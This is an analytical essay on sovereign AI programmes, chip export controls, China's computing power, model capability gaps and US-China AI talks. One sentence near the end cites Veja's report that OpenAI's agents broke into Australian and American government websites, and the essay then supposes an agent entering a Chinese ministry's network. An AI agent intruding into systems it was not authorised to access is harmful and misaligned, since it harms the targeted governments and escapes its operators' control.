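Governments that rely on American or Chinese AI have begun to pay for chips, data centres and models of their own. They call this sovereign AI, which means state control over some or all of what a country's use of AI depends on. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) lists 184 such projects in 67 countries as of June 2026. Most still depend on American technology, and none has produced a model as good as the best American ones. But a country can run its essential services on a less capable model, and can afford to do so.

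### What a middle-sized state can control

Control differs from one layer of the supply chain to the next. The costs in the table are rough estimates by Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Layer | What a middle-sized state can control | Cost | What stays out of its hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many to buy and keep | $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 | Design, manufacture and export licences |
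| Data centres | Location, ownership and who gets access | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical services | Replacement chips |
| Models | Running and adapting an open-weight model | Under $10 million per adapted model | Training at the frontier |
| Data | Storage of national data and access to it | Modest, mainly legal | Data that foreign companies already hold |
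| Skills | Training engineers and testing models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Whether the engineers stay |
| Rules | How people and companies use AI in the country | Modest, mainly legal | Orders that bind foreign suppliers |

*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) distinguishes autonomy (control over AI capabilities) from resilience (the ability to maintain them through a shock). A country that owns a data centre full of imported chips has considerable autonomy today, but its resilience depends on how long the chips last and whether it can buy more.

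Training a frontier model is out of reach for nearly everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Older performance gets cheap quickly, though, because better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level about every eight months. Over two years that is three halvings, so a run that costs $1 billion now would cost

$1 billion ÷ 2³ = $125 million,

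or less if chips improve too. A determined state can therefore build a model that matches the leaders of a year or two ago, if it can find the people. That may be getting easier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

Few governments work on several layers of AI at once. CNAS names India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan as places with working programmes in computing, models and data. Forty percent of the countries in the index have a single project.

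### What the money has bought

The United States and China hold about 90 percent of frontier computing power, according to an estimate that CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes to Epoch AI data published in June 2025. The estimate predates most of the new data centres in the Gulf. Spending elsewhere is also concentrated. The ten biggest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds.

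These totals combine announced intentions with money governments have already spent, as CNAS warns. Chips in use and published models are better evidence of progress. The table gives examples of both and leaves out most private data centres.

| Programme | Money | Chips in use | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €200 billion target, including private investment | About 24,000 in JUPITER, a German supercomputer | Mistral Large 4, from a private French company |
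| India | About $1.25 billion for the national AI mission | About 38,000 that researchers and start-ups could rent at a subsidised price by late 2025 | Sarvam and Param2 |
| South Korea | Undisclosed for its model project | Up to 1,536 H200s used to train one model | A.X K1 |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for public computing by 2030 | 5,448 in the Isambard-AI supercomputer | A national open-weight model planned for late 2026 |
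| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion since 2024, at home and abroad | More than 4,000 in Abu Dhabi's government cloud | Falcon |

The EU has the largest gap between plan and result. It wants to help build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski report for Colossus 2, a single American data centre.

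Europe's expensive electricity is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Woodward and Rogoyski put industrial prices at about twice the American level, which is roughly 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 150 megawatts, so the extra cost is

150,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.08 = about $105 million a year.

The cluster costs $600 million to $1 billion a year if its owner spreads the price over five years. Expensive electricity therefore adds 10 to 18 percent to that annual cost, which could determine where a company builds but would not stop a government that wanted its own capacity.

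Britain has delivered more of what it promised. It set out to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and within a year capacity had grown from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations a second), roughly half the target. Most of that capacity comes from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. It draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The government does not claim in its official plans that Britain will catch up.

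South Korea's A.X K1 shows what a middle-sized state can train from scratch. A consortium led by the mobile operator SK Telecom trained it in about 73 days on 10 trillion tokens and published the weights. The model has 519 billion weights but uses only 33 billion for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion = about 2 × 10²⁴ operations,

a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese runs. Most other models of this kind are smaller still. CNAS counts 21 government-backed models that developers trained without a foreign base, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights. All are far behind the frontier, but some are good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

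India has 11 projects, more than any other country in the index. Its government has focused on applying AI, with models such as Sarvam that handle Indian languages in health care and education. The success of this approach depends on whether clinics and schools use the models, which budgets and chip counts don't measure.

Ranking sovereign AI programmes by budget can be misleading, because chips may account for little of the spending. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 4,000 chips would cost $200 million, or about 6 percent of the budget. The rest presumably pays for software, services and other infrastructure.

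### How far behind is Mistral Large 4?

Mistral Large 4 is the best test of Europe's ability to build AI models. The Paris company Mistral previewed it on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). The model has about a trillion weights and uses 52 billion at a time. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on European infrastructure, but Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the chips were American, 3,800 of them from Nvidia.

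Surge Code, which runs human evaluations of programming models, showed graders two answers to the same request without saying which model wrote them. Graders preferred Mistral Large 4 to two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 64 percent of the time, and to a third, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 56 percent of the time. They preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, only 22 percent of the time.

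The rating system used in chess turns such win rates into distances. The gap to Claude is

400 × log₁₀(78 ÷ 22) = about 220 points,

while Mistral's lead over GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 is about 100 points. On this test Europe has overtaken the Chinese open models but is a long way behind the American leader. Mistral published the results itself, and they cover only programming. In defensive hacking the order changes. On a cybersecurity index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which Mistral also cites, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 57 percent and Mistral Large 4 scores 51.

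General ability is harder to improve than programming. Three weeks of extra training between the preview and the final release raised the score of Mistral's model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, from 28 to 41 percent. On version 5.0.2 of the broader Intelligence Index, the final model scores 26 and the preview 25, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, which draws on the firm's own index. Mistral's next-best model, Medium 3.5, scores only 5, so the company has still improved a lot in one generation.

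Mistral (2026) charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Mistral Large 4, about a twentieth of what Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2. A European ministry that wants a capable open-weight model no longer has to choose a Chinese one.

### Sovereign data centres with American chips

A government that moves its work from an American cloud to its own data centre usually fills it with American chips. Nvidia supplies at least 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index, and the share is probably higher because some projects do not disclose their chips. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and about half disclose an American one. CNAS concludes that national data centres only shift a country's exposure "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another".

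Countries that depend on foreign AI suppliers would feel the loss of model access much sooner than a ban on chip sales. Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 within hours of the June order. A chip ban stops future deliveries, but installed chips keep working, as Chinese developers found with the H800. A government with its own chips would have years to find another supplier, although its fixed stock would meet a shrinking share of growing demand.

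In a sudden crisis, who operates a data centre matters more than who made its chips. Abu Dhabi's government cloud and the Isambard-AI supercomputer both use Nvidia chips. The Abu Dhabi cloud keeps its data in the emirate, but it is a deployment of Oracle's cloud, so the US government could order Oracle to switch it off. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, and no American company is in a position to shut it down.

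A country that owns the chips is still subject to American rules about their use, such as the November 2026 limits on renting them to Chinese companies. CNAS finds it hard to imagine that any sovereign computing project outside China will be wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

### Why Europe built Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski compare sovereign AI with satellite navigation. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made its civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Most European governments were NATO allies with no particular reason to expect a cut-off, but they still built their own system, Galileo. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

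Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country's promise not to cut off its allies is never fully credible, so allies will pay for a duplicate system. They think the problem is worse in AI, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

The comparison with Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is more useful for explaining why allies want their own AI than for predicting whether they will succeed. Galileo's first services began in 2016. Europe could take that long because what users needed from satellite navigation barely changed. A receiver that finds its position to within a few metres is about as useful now as it was in 2000, whereas a language model from even three years ago is a poor substitute for a current one. Phones can also use GPS and Galileo together at almost no extra cost, while a government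 that runs its own AI has to pay for a second set of chips.

Galileo was not fully independent either. In 2024, when Russian rockets were unavailable and Europe's new Ariane 6 was late, the EU launched Galileo satellites on Falcon 9 rockets made by the American company SpaceX. Once in orbit, the satellites worked without American permission. Imported chips can give a country similar independence, but it has to replace them more often than satellites.

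### What changed after June 2026

After the Anthropic shutdown, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. But most of the sovereign AI programmes were already under way. CNAS (2026) had written in February that many countries were hedging in case Washington changed its rules, restricted access or used their dependence as leverage. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit began its £500 million investment phase in April.

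The share of infrastructure and model projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between the April and August editions of the index. The later edition covers projects only up to June, so little of that rise can be a response to the order. The order probably gave governments a stronger argument for spending they had already planned. Its effect on new budgets will be easier to judge in 2027.

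### Would the fallback plan work?

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that the governments of dependent states negotiate guaranteed access to foreign models, run other models on their own chips, keep copies of open weights and share the cost with neighbours. They do not think these states should try to match the frontier. They also advise organisations to have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to practise switching to a local model regularly.

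Guaranteed access is the weakest part of the proposed agreements. They would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier's government broke the agreement. Such terms would have helped in June, when the order treated British users like Chinese ones. But a president who believes a model is dangerous may ignore the agreement, and no court could quickly force him to restore access. A government is more likely to keep its promise if it fears retaliation. South Korea could withhold high-bandwidth memory, most of which it makes for American AI chips, and the Netherlands could withhold ASML's products, but Kenya has no similar leverage.

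American companies also want foreign customers, which gives Washington a reason to offer better terms. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the success of the US export programme may depend on meeting partners' demands for sovereignty. CNAS has since said that full adoption of American technology abroad is neither a realistic nor a wise goal, and it wants Washington to make access more predictable.

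Running models locally is the most reliable part of the plan, and a middle-sized state can pay for it. A compressed version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's B200s. At $50,000 per chip, including the server, $100 million would buy

$100 million ÷ (4 × $50,000) = 500 copies,

before the cost of buildings, electricity and staff. Each copy can serve many people at once. Kimi K3 is harder to keep in reserve, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for each installation, or $3.2 million at the same price. A government that stores K3's weights without the chips to run them has no working fallback.

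The reserve also has to include the models that national projects build on. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose their base models, 14 use Meta's Llama. Chinese base models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Washington has considered restrictions on Chinese open models, and Beijing may restrict its next ones, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights rather than rely on a website for downloads. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells national security agencies to adapt models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

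A stored model can summarise documents, sort security alerts and review ordinary code, but it can't replace frontier models for every purpose. It would help less against an attacker with a much better model, and July's tests of Kimi K3 found that open models were still well behind at exploiting software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski say that most successful intrusions exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A small country would do better to spend its next million dollars on fixing those than on a slightly larger model.

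Countries can make larger purchases by pooling resources. EU countries already share supercomputers through a joint programme called EuroHPC, and the UAE has financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Pooling has not been tested in the situation it is meant for, a loss of access to foreign models. If that happened across Europe, every member's hospitals, banks and security agencies would want the shared chips at once. The governments need to agree in advance who gets priority, or the host country will be able to decide.

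## What the controls have done to the distribution of AI capability

The United States and China hold most of the world's frontier computing power, so the distribution of AI capability depends mostly on the gap between them. By early 2026 China had access to roughly a seventh of the world's AI computing power, including chips it rented abroad, but its best models were only about seven months behind the best American ones. It is hard to tell how much of either gap the controls caused, because nobody can observe how China would have done without them.

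### The missing comparison

If Chinese companies would have bought a quarter of the world's AI chips without the controls, they would now own the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. By the most detailed public count, China has about 1.8 million, so the controls would have reduced its stock by nearly two-thirds. If Chinese companies would have bought only a tenth, or 2 million, the controls have reduced the stock very little. Both shares are plausible. China had large internet companies eager for chips before 2022, but American companies have since spent enormous sums on AI, and Beijing has turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell.

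Comparing the test scores of Chinese and American models avoids guessing at chip sales, but a steady Chinese lag could mean either that the controls did nothing or that they stopped China from catching up.

Economists compare companies subject to a rule with similar companies that are not, before and after it takes effect. If sales grow 2 percent in the regulated group and 10 percent in the comparison group, they attribute the 8-point difference to the rule. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate and that the rule did not affect the comparison group. The second assumption often fails, because an unlisted Chinese company may win customers from a listed one. The estimate then exaggerates the damage to the listed company and is a poor guide to the effect on China as a whole.

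### China's computing power by source

In the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria adds up the chips from every source he could find, converting them to H100 equivalents by processing speed.

| Source | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
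| Huawei chips, including those with dies made abroad | 701,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 for all Chinese designs |
| Other Chinese companies' chips | 203,000 | Included above |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Some of the Huawei chips came from abroad through intermediaries. Zakaria's count includes 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which together need about 1.9 million dies. TSMC had illicitly made more than that for Huawei by the end of 2024. If TSMC made all of the dies in these chips, Chinese factories made less than a quarter of the computing power that Zakaria counts as domestic.

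The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the low figures to the sum of the high ones. The sources are unlikely to all be at their low or high ends at once, and if their errors are independent, the range narrows to about 2.2 million to 4 million. But the individual ranges may be wrong too. The announcement of the Super Micro case by prosecutors was enough to raise Zakaria's estimate of smuggling in 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100s.

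The count leaves out H200s because their sales were still uncertain when Zakaria wrote. The roughly 89,000 that Nvidia may have sold since would add only 3 percent to the total, but the 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong would add a fifth. Measuring chips by speed also undervalues the nearly 1.5 million H20s that China bought, which count as only 224,000 H100s despite their fast memory.

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino starts from the work that Chinese chips have to do. He estimates that answering users' requests and similar tasks keeps 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Chips in service are busy about 55 percent of the time, and training needs another 128,000, so China needs at least

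237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000 = about 560,000 H100s.

Corvino then assumes that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, because the rest are in transit, in reserve or between jobs. This gives a total of 2.8 million chips, the same as Zakaria's. Although the two worked separately, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total depends heavily on the assumed share. It would be 5.6 million if 10 percent of the chips were in use, and 1.9 million if 30 percent were.

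An official Chinese figure, which a reader mentioned in a comment on Zakaria's article, is a better check on the chips inside China. By that figure, the country had 1,590,000 petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second) of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit numbers, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

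Renting is the least certain source. King (2026) argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 percent to China's computing power. Rented chips would then make up about 38 percent of the total, compared with 36 percent in Zakaria's count and the 25 percent that the Institute for Progress expects by the end of 2026. Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use distant chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. A reader objected that this delay matters little, which is probably right, because the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other, inside the data centre. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

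### The gap with the United States

The five largest American owners have the equivalent of roughly 14.2 million H100s. Compared with the chips inside China, their lead is

14.2 ÷ 1.8 = about 8 to 1.

Chips that Chinese companies rent count for China if the question is who can use them. If American companies own all of the rented chips, the ratio falls to

(14.2 − 1.0) ÷ 2.8 = about 5 to 1.

This second ratio would be between 2.6 and 7.6 across ChinaTalk's range. The true American lead is somewhat larger, because other American companies also own chips. But American data centres also serve customers in the rest of the world, most of which has little computing power of its own.

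The US government has done more to narrow the performance gap between individual chips than the gap in total computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that loosening the export rules could reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Few H200s have reached mainland China, so most Chinese companies have yet to benefit.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

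Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025 on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI also reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison differs from the one between countries because the open-weight group leaves out closed Chinese models and includes open American ones.

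The lag in months depends on how one measures it. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025 with a score of 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so by release dates Kimi was about seven months behind. Another method divides the gap in scores by the speed of progress at the frontier, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. The best American model that day, GPT-5 Pro, scored just over 150, for a lag of

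(150.3 − 145.1) ÷ 14 × 12 = about 4.5 months.

Twelve days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, and the same calculation gave 7.7 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's results, which makes the estimate less dependent on launch dates.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 goes further, describing the gap as "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), it found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's top model was 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Earlier editions of the index took this percentage from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the new figure comes from the same source, where a typical top rating is 1,500, the lead is about 40 points and the American model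 would win roughly 56 percent of votes. Voters may not notice differences that matter for hard technical work. In July's hacking tests, which were harder, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's index is therefore probably a better guide to the most demanding uses, and Stanford's to everyday ones.

### Why the lag is shorter than the chip gap suggests

A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings. If the quality of a country's models depended only on its total computing power, and the computing power needed for large models doubles every six to ten months, China would be 14 to 23 months behind. Its actual lag is about seven months.

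Part of the explanation is that a single training run uses a small share of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed could do that in 12 days, and 10,000 chips are less than half a percent of China's estimated total. A developer with enough good chips for one run can therefore stay close to the frontier even when the country is short of them.

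Later developers also need less computing power. Better methods halve the requirement every eight months, so a company seven months behind needs about 55 percent of the original amount. Distilling American models can reduce this further.

Even so, computing power predicts scores poorly when companies use it differently. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 in July 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 120 times as many as training Kimi K2 Thinking, though it calls the Grok figure speculative.

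The gap in chips matters more when a company wants to serve many people or run many experiments. Corvino assumes that an H100 can process about 800,000 tokens an hour. Suppose 100 million people each used an AI agent that processed 100,000 tokens a day. They would need

100 million × 100,000 ÷ (800,000 × 24) = about 520,000 H100s

running day and night, nearly a fifth of all the chips China can use. Training a good model once takes a small fraction of that.

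Chinese developers' combined training compute also looks small. Corvino estimates that together they use 298 million H100-hours a year for training and related research. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, this is about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 alone. Both figures could be far off, but they suggest that Chinese developers have much less compute for experiments that might fail.

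Global token use has been growing about fivefold a year. If Chinese demand grew at that rate in 2026 and training stayed constant, China would need at least 2.3 million H100s in service by the end of the year. To reach that number, it would have to put about 80 percent of its chips into service. A shortage would probably show up first as higher prices, usage limits and slower adoption, which benchmark scores do not measure.

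### What the controls did to companies

The best evidence on costs to American companies concerns the Entity List and similar lists, not limits on AI chips. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares companies that exported to China with American suppliers of similar size in the same industries whose Chinese customers the government had listed.

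In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent more than general market movements would explain. The average loss was $857 million, or about $130 billion across 156 companies. Suppliers' revenue then fell 8.6 percent and employment 6.6 percent relative to the comparison group, although investment did not fall significantly. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps fearing that those customers would resell the goods. Over the following three years, the suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

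The share-price data end in 2022, before demand for AI chips outran supply. In 2026 Nvidia is much more likely to find other buyers for the chips it cannot sell to China, so it may not suffer the same losses. Lower revenue also does not prove that American companies innovated less. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the financial accounts of 30 chip companies and what their executives told investors. It found no negative effect on innovation, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

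*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) examines two other trade effects in monthly data from 2017 to August 2024. It estimates that controls covering whole categories of goods reduced American chip exports to China by 22 to 36 percent, and that chipmaking equipment exports to China from other major producers rose by 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year. These equipment exports rose by 139 percent from the European Union and 65 percent from Japan, but fell by 38 percent from Taiwan.

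Bonnet and colleagues calculate that American chip sales fell by as much as they would have under an export tax of 4 to 7 percent. Customs categories combine the best AI chips with many ordinary ones, which helps explain why the effect seems too small for a near-ban on the best chips. The rise in equipment sales is better evidence that acting without allies sends business to them. But most of that rise came after the controls of late 2023, when Chinese factories also feared new Dutch and Japanese restrictions, so some of it was probably stockpiling that will reduce later purchases.

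Being listed under US export controls seriously damages Chinese companies but does not usually destroy them. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and finds that listed companies' revenue fell by 58 percent, assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent relative to similar companies. The measures that might predict bankruptcy did not change significantly. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa work for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government. Their estimates do not show how much of the lost business went to other Chinese companies or to new ones that the listed companies set up.

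The studies disagree about innovation:

- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, examined a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses. They compared Chinese importers of restricted goods with importers of goods that the rule narrowly left out. The affected companies raised research spending by 49 percent and patenting by 41 percent.
- Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study, compared 182 listed companies with similar unlisted ones, using patents filed from 2006 to 2021. Listing reduced both the number and the quality of patents.

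The kind of access companies lost may explain part of the difference. In the World Bank study, the fall came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors. A company that loses a supplier can pay engineers to develop a substitute, but it cannot easily replace experienced research partners. Cao and colleagues also found slightly more patenting in fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, and less in fields that use it.

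Neither study covers the chip rules that began in October 2022. Patents are also an imperfect measure of technical ability, since a Chinese company can patent a new etching method without being able to make 5-nanometre chips at a profit. Patent applications can also fall because a market has become less attractive. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields, which may mean only that American companies had fewer products to protect there.

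Tracing China's dependence on American science is difficult for a similar reason. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) notes that earlier work looked for citations of American research in Chinese patents with foreign counterparts, which make up only 1 percent of Chinese patents. It instead matches scientific phrases in all 6.7 million invention patents produced in China with the papers where those phrases probably originated.

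### Compute advantage or backfire?

King concludes that the controls on chip sales appear to be working overall. On this view, they preserve an American advantage in computing power, which becomes more valuable as AI use grows. This explains why Chinese companies applied to buy so many American chips, and why they rent and smuggle others.

The controls explain the stable lag less well. Washington tightened them repeatedly between 2022 and 2025, but China's models did not fall steadily further behind. Supporters can reply that the controls leaked. By ChinaTalk's count, about two-thirds of China's computing power comes from foreign chips that its companies bought, smuggled or rented. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the claim that the controls held China back hard to test, because leaks can explain away any short lag.

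Critics argue that the controls backfired. CEPA concluded during the Biden administration that American pressure seemed to be speeding up Chinese innovation while depriving American companies of the revenue they need to stay ahead. It relied on the New York Fed study and on research into controls between 2007 and 2019, so its evidence mostly covers the period before the AI chip rules. Brookings argued in January 2025 that scarcity "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power efficiently.

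This view explains the growth of Chinese toolmakers and the listed companies' switch to domestic suppliers. It does less to explain Chinese companies' continued demand for Nvidia chips and Huawei's small share of total computing output. American developers can also build efficient models without a chip shortage. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It scored 140 on Epoch AI's index, while DeepSeek's V3.1, released the same month and trained with slightly fewer operations, scored 139. When Chinese developers publish their efficient methods, American companies can use them too, on many more chips.

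The controls have probably limited the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best model. They have also strengthened Chinese suppliers, though not yet enough to replace foreign chips.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips could provide a better test, though even full enforcement might not change the lag enough to settle the argument. If China lost all of its rented capacity, its computing power would fall from 2.8 million H100s to 1.8 million. That drop is about two-thirds of a doubling, or four to six months of growth in the computing needs of large models, while Epoch AI's measured lag has varied by ten months since 2023.

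## What the controls have done to cooperation and safety norms

Supporters of chip controls often argue that a lead over China gives American developers time to be careful. Critics reply that cutting China off makes both countries more hostile and hurried. The evidence so far does not fully support either side. American and Chinese leaders kept meeting while Washington tightened its chip rules, but by early December 2026 they had agreed on little more than a dialogue and a channel for warnings. Neither government had traded chips for safety measures.

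### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

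A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. If this maximum is high, capability decides the race and cutting corners helps little. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with a maximum of 1, where cutting corners helps a lot.

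| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk here rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams know how close their rivals are, because a team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions.

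The last column matters most for export controls, since the United States and China can roughly measure each other's models. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). The two are equal when

s = Δ ÷ e,

which is the most safety the leader can afford without tempting the second team to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent.

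Both predictions follow from this formula. If chip controls widen the lead to 0.4 and change nothing else, safety rises to 0.8 and the risk halves to 20 percent. If they also raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50 percent. Controls therefore make the race safer only if they widen the lead proportionally more than they raise enmity.

The model is very simple, and its numbers are only illustrations. A reader commenting in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, objects that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. That is true of everyday reliability, which customers notice, but less true of rare disasters, which a company may not see in testing and may not pay for in full.

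### Who would spend the lead on safety?

American officials connect the US lead in AI with diplomacy. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted that the United States and China would be holding talks on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected the United States to write its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

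In the model, a longer lead automatically makes the leader more careful, but Trump's remarks suggest that he sees the US lead as something to protect by moving fast. In September he put the lead at a year or more and told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said that a leader should not open its technology to a rival.

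The larger problem is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are racing each other, so an American lead of seven months over China does not give any of them seven months to spare. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro while the best Chinese model was still behind both. A company that paused for safety would have fallen behind an American competitor before a Chinese one.

Supporters of the controls can reply that Washington has authority over all the American companies and could slow them together, but would hesitate to do so if China were close behind. This is a good argument for having a lead. But the government's main step so far, September's White House accord, is voluntary, so the lead has made caution easier without compelling anyone to be cautious.

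### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China used the talks partly to complain about US restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides announced no agreement and held no second round before Joe Biden left office. In November 2024, though, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

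Talks resumed under Trump after his visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). By July they were planning the first session of Trump's presidency for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials then discussed AI as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

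The clearest results came from Xi's visit to Washington later that month. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The dialogue would next meet by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

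Neither government explained what would count as an incident or how much it would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). This matters because OpenAI's agents had already broken into Australian and American government websites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. If an American agent got into a Chinese ministry's network, Washington would have to decide whether to report it before knowing how far the agent had gone. Veja reported that, as of 19 November, the two sides had not yet settled the details.

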